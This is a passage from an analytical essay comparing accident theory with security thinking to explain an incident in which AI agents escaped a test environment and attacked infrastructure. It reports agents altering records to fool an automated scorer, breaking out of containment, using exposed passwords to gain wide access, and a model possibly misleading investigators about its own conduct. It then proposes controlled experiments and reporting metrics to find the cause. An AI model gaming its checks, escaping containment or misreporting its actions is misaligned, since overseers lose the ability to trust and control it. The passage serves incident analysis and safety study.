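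The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. METR found altered records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small tests, and the reasoning it saw was only about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. A faulty gauge can mislead an operator, but it does not change its reading to suit whoever is likely to check it. Security engineers are used to opponents who adapt in this way, and they try to limit what an intruder can reach, whatever its reasons. Their approach explains better than accident theory how a few exposed passwords led to such wide access.

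Still, accident theories also cover people with aims of their own, whom Turner, Vaughan and Rasmussen all studied. Like the workers in Rasmussen's model, OpenAI's agents tried different ways of doing their tasks, and training had rewarded some methods that crossed a boundary. OpenAI now proposes to reward models for staying within bounds and to set clear thresholds for intervening during training, which is comparable to Rasmussen's advice to make the limit visible.

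Leveson's approach can also explain an accident in which nothing broke, whatever the reason for the breach. Here, the constraint was that agents must stay inside the test environment, and OpenAI's controls did not enforce it. This explanation is correct, but it would fit any break-out, so an engineer who wants to know how many attempts a barrier must survive still has to study the agents.

The remedies also overlap. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That reduction would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven. Containment would still have mattered, because a single agent found the method that opened Hugging Face's servers.

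People saw part of the problem and restarted the work, which gave the agents weeks to find a way out. Accident theory is the better explanation of this, but it does not explain why so many agents looked for a way out or why they kept finding one.

### What would settle the question

METR could not decide between these explanations, because the agreed scope of its investigation left out the safeguards, OpenAI's response and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's report covers all of these, but OpenAI has an interest in the answers. METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts, and it says it cannot rule out that the model's account was misleading. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether a developer's remedies address the cause.

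The most informative evidence would come from repeating the evaluation in a sealed copy of the original environment and changing one condition at a time:

| Change | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| Same model, repaired controls | If agents stay inside, weak controls were the main problem; if they find new routes after each repair, alignment matters more |
| Equally capable model with different training, original controls | If agents leave open routes alone, training explains much of the incident |
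| Same model and controls, only solvable tasks | If agents stop looking for ways out, the design of the test was a large part of the cause |

More than one change might work, since an accident can have several necessary conditions. Anthropic found break-ins in one run in 23,500. To show that they are rarer than that, investigators would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in, by the one-in-twenty standard applied earlier to aircraft carriers.

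Future incident reports could supply other missing figures. The number of alerts that responders handled in the same weeks would show whether the important ones stood out. The time from each alert to a decision, and from the decision to its effect, would show whether people were too slow or chose not to act. Reports should also include the research model's share of all the agents launched. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model, but this shows that it was more prone to attack only if its share of all agents was smaller. Reports should also include the number of attempts that safeguards blocked, and how many further barriers remained each time one failed.
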